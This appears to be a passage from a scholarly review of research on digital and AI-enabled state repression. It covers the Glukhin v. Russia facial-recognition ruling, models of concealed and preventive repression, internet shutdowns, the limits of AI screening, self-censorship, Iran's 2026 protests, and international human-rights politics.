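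Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition. Their report referred only to "operational-search activities", and Russian law did not require them to record their use of the technology or tell him about it. The Court still accepted that they had used it, because the pictures contained nothing else that identified him, and the government neither offered another explanation for how quickly police identified him nor answered when the judges asked directly. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, had also reported many similar cases in which police never admitted in writing to using the technology.

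The judges held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros in damages. They added that using facial recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could discourage others from speaking and assembling. In the terms of Lupu's 2013 article, the Court overcame the lack of evidence by drawing conclusions from the government's silence. Other courts could do the same, provided they are independent. The Russian courts had summarily dismissed Glukhin's complaints about how the police identified him.

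In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the Court declined to decide whether facial recognition is justified in general. Cocito (2024) points out that the Court called the technology highly intrusive but did not find it inconsistent with fundamental rights, provided that detailed rules and safeguards govern its use. The precedent matters for countries that remain in the European human rights system, but Russia left in September 2022, ten months before the judgment. By then Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras, up from about 3,500 in 2017. Glukhin could sue because the police had arrested him, but someone who stayed home for fear of the cameras would have had no arrest to challenge.

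## How later scholars have used and disputed the argument, 2022 to 2026

Steinberg, Loyle and Carugati, in *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace*, cite a 2020 draft of Dragu and Lupu's article for the point that digital repression is "by no means limited to authoritarian states". This goes beyond the model, in which the only danger to the government is an opposition group that might bring it down, because an elected government can also lose office at the polls. Steinberg and colleagues give their own reason to expect digital repression in democracies, where leaders may prefer methods that are hard to detect because voters may punish them for violence.

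Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, do not cite Dragu and Lupu, but they use the same distinction to compare six AI systems. Four are used in countries they class as democracies (the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel) and two in autocracies, one in Xinjiang and one in Russia. They find weak oversight and the pooling of personal data in both groups, but link "anticipatory repression", meaning coercion and intimidation carried out in advance to keep control, only to the two systems in autocracies. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this difference fits the narrower scope of the 2021 model.

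Cupać, Schopmans and Tuncer-Ebetürk (2024), in *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence*, list the 2021 article among their references and argue that AI gives autocracies more ways to control citizens. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, want machine-learning researchers to work on privacy protection, on explaining how models reach their decisions, and on tools that help people resist surveillance. Privacy protection would make repression harder, a possibility that Dragu and Lupu's model excludes.

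Barez and colleagues also describe surveillance systems that make decisions without human involvement, which is relevant to Lupu's earlier work on soldiers. Poland's security service had an estimated 84,000 informers in 1981, when it was trying to undermine Solidarity. Steinberg and colleagues note that new technology can do as much surveillance with far fewer people, although one agent's defection may harm a government more when it has only a few agents than when it has thousands. Automation may therefore leave fewer people able to refuse an order or leak a document, but make each of them more important.

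### Measuring repression that nobody sees

If preventive repression works, researchers have no protest to count and perhaps no victim to interview. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*. They also examine why governments hide some repression and publicize the rest, a question Dragu and Lupu left to later work.

In their model, activists decide whether to organize. If they do, the government either concedes or represses them, and it can spend resources to conceal the repression. The public sees any concessions or open repression, then decides whether to protest. Open repression reveals that a movement exists. If people see neither concessions nor repression, they cannot tell whether activists never organized or the government secretly repressed them.

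When concealment becomes easier, the government hides some of the repression it would have done openly. It also represses in some cases where it would have conceded, because repression is now less likely to provoke public protest. Suppose a government faces organized activists 100 times a year (the numbers here are invented). At first it concedes 40 times, represses openly 40 times and secretly 20 times. After concealment becomes easier, it concedes 20 times, represses openly 20 times and secretly 60 times. Total repression has risen from 60 cases to 80, but outside monitors see it fall by half.

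Titova and colleagues used the final report of Brazil's National Truth Commission to study repression under the country's military regime, which instructed its torturers to "press hard without leaving marks". They found that when revealed repression was higher, concealed repression tended to be lower. This supports the idea that governments substitute one for the other, though a truth commission can record only what it uncovers.

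Concealment is a third possible explanation for a decline in recorded violence, besides the restraint and prevention that Dragu and Lupu contrasted. Unlike prevention, it means the violence still happened. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, uses Freedom House scores in deciding which countries are eligible for its aid, so it could reward a government for hiding more violence. Conversely, better monitoring makes concealment harder, so total repression may fall while recorded repression rises. Fariss had argued that monitors' standards changed over time, but here the record is misleading because governments choose what to reveal.

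Titova and colleagues use their model to infer total repression from visible repression and surveys of what the public thinks of the opposition, rather than trying to find the hidden cases. They also try to account for deterrence, since activists who expect repression may never organize, leaving the government no need to repress them.

They applied the method to Russia month by month from 2020 to 2025. Revealed repression rose, much as it does in the ratings by Freedom House and Varieties of Democracy, a research project that surveys experts on each country, but their estimate of total repression stayed close to its maximum throughout. They suggest that the government concealed more of its repression in the earlier years, particularly before it invaded Ukraine. If so, the main change was in how openly the government repressed. Repression became more visible even though Moscow had been adding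 thousands of surveillance cameras. One would not expect this if technology simply moved repression out of sight, but the war may explain it.

Titova and colleagues also estimate repression of activists whose success the public would consider beneficial. This estimated repression fell, which they take to mean that Russians increasingly saw action against activists as legitimate. But Russians may also have become more afraid to tell pollsters that they sympathized with the opposition. The estimates are a proof of concept, and they depend on honest answers and on the model correctly describing how the government and the public respond to each other.

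Another approach, which Titova and colleagues attribute to Andirin and colleagues (2025), is to estimate the range of protest probabilities in a given place and period and use the top of that range to measure preventive repression. If the chance of a protest reached 60 percent in one city under the most favorable conditions but never exceeded 10 percent in another, the lower maximum would suggest more prevention in the second city. However, it is hard to show that people there are not simply more content.

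LaVelle's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Computer World*, examines internet shutdowns, a cruder way of hiding events. Access Now, a digital rights organization, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. LaVelle cites Dragu and Lupu on how hard it is for people in autocracies to win respect for their rights without outside help, then asks whether outside pressure is followed by shutdowns.

The data cover all countries monthly from 2016 to 2022. Each one-unit increase in mass mobilization, on a scale from about −3.4 to 4, was associated with 32 percent more internet and telephone disruptions. Each additional shaming event was associated with about 1.7 percent more disruptions, and ten with about 18 percent more. When LaVelle let the effect of shaming vary with mobilization, shaming had no significant effect at a mobilization score of zero, but at a score of 2 each event was associated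 with about 2.6 percent more disruptions.

These results fit the worry that governments respond to publicity by cutting off evidence, but they do not establish it, because advocates criticize governments more when abuses are worse and shutdowns themselves attract criticism. The measure of shaming also includes some appeals for humanitarian aid, so it may partly reflect wars and disasters. LaVelle did not test whether shutdowns make shaming less effective, the question most important to advocates. When a government cuts the internet because crowds have already gathered, it is reacting to dissent it failed to prevent.

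### Whether AI makes prevention work

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can pick out future opponents from a whole population. Their argument is relevant to a basic part of the 2021 model, the chance that a given amount of effort will stop a group before it organizes.

Any system that rates how risky people are needs a threshold above which the police take notice. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, whose treatment may turn them against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that it is worst when opponents are rare.

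Suppose 100 people in a million are real opponents, the one-in-ten-thousand rate they use as an example. A system that correctly classifies 99 percent of opponents and 99 percent of everyone else catches 99 opponents and wrongly flags 9,999 other people. The table adds a second, equally accurate check of only the people flagged by the first.

| Screening | Opponents flagged | Others flagged | Opponents as a share of those flagged |
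|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Second check, with independent errors | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Second check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 98 | about 5,000 | 2% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That is too strong, since a good second check removes 99 percent of the false alarms. How much a second check helps depends largely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. A face match and a record of phone calls may be wrong for different reasons, but two programs trained on the same police files will tend to flag the same people. Anastasopoulos and Lian also point out that human review creates a backlog. A language model could read flagged people's messages much faster than an analyst, but it would still depend on the records it was given.

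Police can also avoid the problem by searching a smaller group. If they already know an activist with 1,000 contacts, 50 of whom are opponents, a system with the same 99 percent accuracy would catch about 50 opponents and wrongly flag about 10 other people. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the police already have a suspect. Movements often grow through friends and colleagues, so following a suspect's contacts may be enough to stop many movements.

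A government may also tolerate false alarms. China has reportedly detained more than a million Muslims in Xinjiang, which suggests that it will accept a very large number of errors when they affect a minority. It may be less tolerant when the same tools anger the majority. During the covid pandemic, Chinese phones displayed a colored health code that determined where a person could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from traveling to a protest. This was clearly preventive repression, but it also showed the public that officials could misuse the system. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such episodes produce "threshold whiplash", in which the government tightens controls, provokes anger and then abruptly loosens them.

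Accuracy also declines as people adapt by inventing new slang, leaving their phones at home or moving to private chats, because the program was trained on their earlier behavior. Local officials distort the data too, hiding unrest when their superiors want calm and exaggerating threats when they want vigilance. More computing power does not stop the evasion or the misreporting.

Yet surveillance can work even when it is inaccurate, provided that people believe in it. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, who do not cite Dragu and Lupu, show how. In their model, each person has a level of dissent, from 0 to 1, that they would like to express, and a boldness, *b*, that measures how much expressing it matters to them. The authority chooses how much dissent to tolerate (*k*), how closely to watch (*v*) and how severely to punish (*s*). If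 it punishes all offenses equally, a person speaks freely despite the threat only when their desired dissent exceeds

(*bk* + *vs*) / (*b* − (1 − *v*)*s*),

provided that *b* is greater than (1 − *v*)*s*. People who want to express more than the authority tolerates, but who fall short of this level, censor themselves.

With a boldness of 2, a tolerance of 0.1 and a severity of 1, people whose desired dissent is above 0.33 speak out when surveillance is 0.2. When surveillance rises to 0.8, only those above 0.56 do, and those between the two thresholds fall back to what the authority permits. The same holds if people go by their own estimates of how closely the authority is watching, so exaggerating the power of AI can silence them. This supports Anastasopoulos and Lian's advice to publicize AI's failures.

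Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that adjusts its policy by trial and error over a population of 100,000. In one run, it began with little tolerance but gradually came to allow all dissent, because punishing nearly everyone would have been too great a burden. It then tightened its rules as less bold people gave in, and ended with almost no dissent and little need to punish anyone. An outside observer would see the same calm that Dragu and Lupu warned against mistaking for respect for rights, but in this run it rested on the threat of very severe punishment. The authority almost never found a way to suppress people who wanted a moderate amount of dissent and had enough boldness, a trait with no equivalent in Dragu and Lupu's 2021 model.

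### Iran in January 2026

After the protests that began in 2022, the Iranian government installed its street cameras to detect women who broke its dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that women kept defying the code. The protests of January 2026 spread to all 31 provinces and were the largest since 1979. The government used live ammunition and foreign Shia militias against the protesters.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give a death toll of possibly more than thirty thousand. That figure is uncertain, and the internet shutdown made deaths harder to document. Even a tenth of it would far exceed the hundreds killed in Cairo in August 2013. Either toll is hard to reconcile with the expectation that governments with better technology will commit fewer violent abuses.

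Dragu and Lupu could reply that their claim is about how often opposition groups emerge, other things being equal. One uprising does not show how many others the government prevented, and Iranians' grievances may have grown faster than its ability to control them. The street cameras are also a poor test of the claim, since the government installed them to enforce a dress code rather than to find organizers.

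This reply defends the model better than it supports the hope of less violence. The number of deaths depends on how many uprisings occur and how many people die in each. If ten uprisings would have killed 100 people each, and prevention stops nine of them but the tenth kills 3,000, the total triples. There is some reason to expect fewer but deadlier uprisings, because prevention probably stops weak groups more easily than strong ones, and a government facing a strong group has more reason to shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people under surveillance feign loyalty, which can mislead rulers about how much discontent there is. A government that learns of the discontent only when millions are in the streets has few peaceful options besides concessions.

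Using foreign militias fits Lupu's account of how rulers guard against disobedience. A foreign fighter probably has no relatives in the crowd and can leave if the regime falls, so he has less reason than an Iranian conscript to care whether others will refuse to shoot.

Technology may have done more to hide the killings than to prevent the uprising. According to Steinberg and colleagues, a single point of control connected Iran's more than four million internet addresses in 2011, which made the country easy to cut off. Iran later made its network more complex to protect it from foreign intrusion, and developed a wider range of tools to monitor users and restrict access.

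### Technology or international politics

Technology plays a smaller part in a rival explanation for the worsening of human rights. Authoritarian governments have become richer and more assertive since the 1990s, and they increasingly protect one another. When the UN Human Rights Council sought to investigate China's treatment of the Uyghurs in 2019, like-minded governments helped shield China. After popular uprisings in Georgia, Ukraine and other post-Soviet states in the 2000s, governments copied one another's laws restricting civil society groups, especially groups with foreign ties. These laws are preventive repression that needs no digital technology, because a group that loses its funding may never organize a protest.

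Meanwhile the United States, which had inconsistently applied pressure in the other direction, has largely stopped doing so. During Donald Trump's second term it has left the Human Rights Council again, cut its UN funding and eliminated its main foreign aid agency. It has also reportedly become the first country to withdraw from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine each other's human rights records. The aid cuts affected Freedom House's support for dissidents from autocracies.

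Average scores for liberal democracy were roughly level from 1999 to 2012 and had fallen by around 10 percent by 2024. Digital surveillance and authoritarian power both grew in that period, so timing alone cannot show which explanation matters more. The explanations are also compatible. In Dragu and Lupu's game-theoretic model, foreign pressure makes repression less worthwhile for the government, so preventive repression rises when that pressure is withdrawn, just as it does when a technology helps only the government.

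The two explanations lead to different advice. If technology is the main cause, restoring American pressure would achieve less each year as surveillance became cheaper. Encryption and export controls would leave most of the problem in place if the main cause is international politics.

Researchers could use the American withdrawal to compare them. They could take countries with similar surveillance technology and check whether repression has grown faster where local rights groups depended more on American money. However, the same cuts may have left fewer people to document abuses, so recorded repression could fall where actual repression has risen most.
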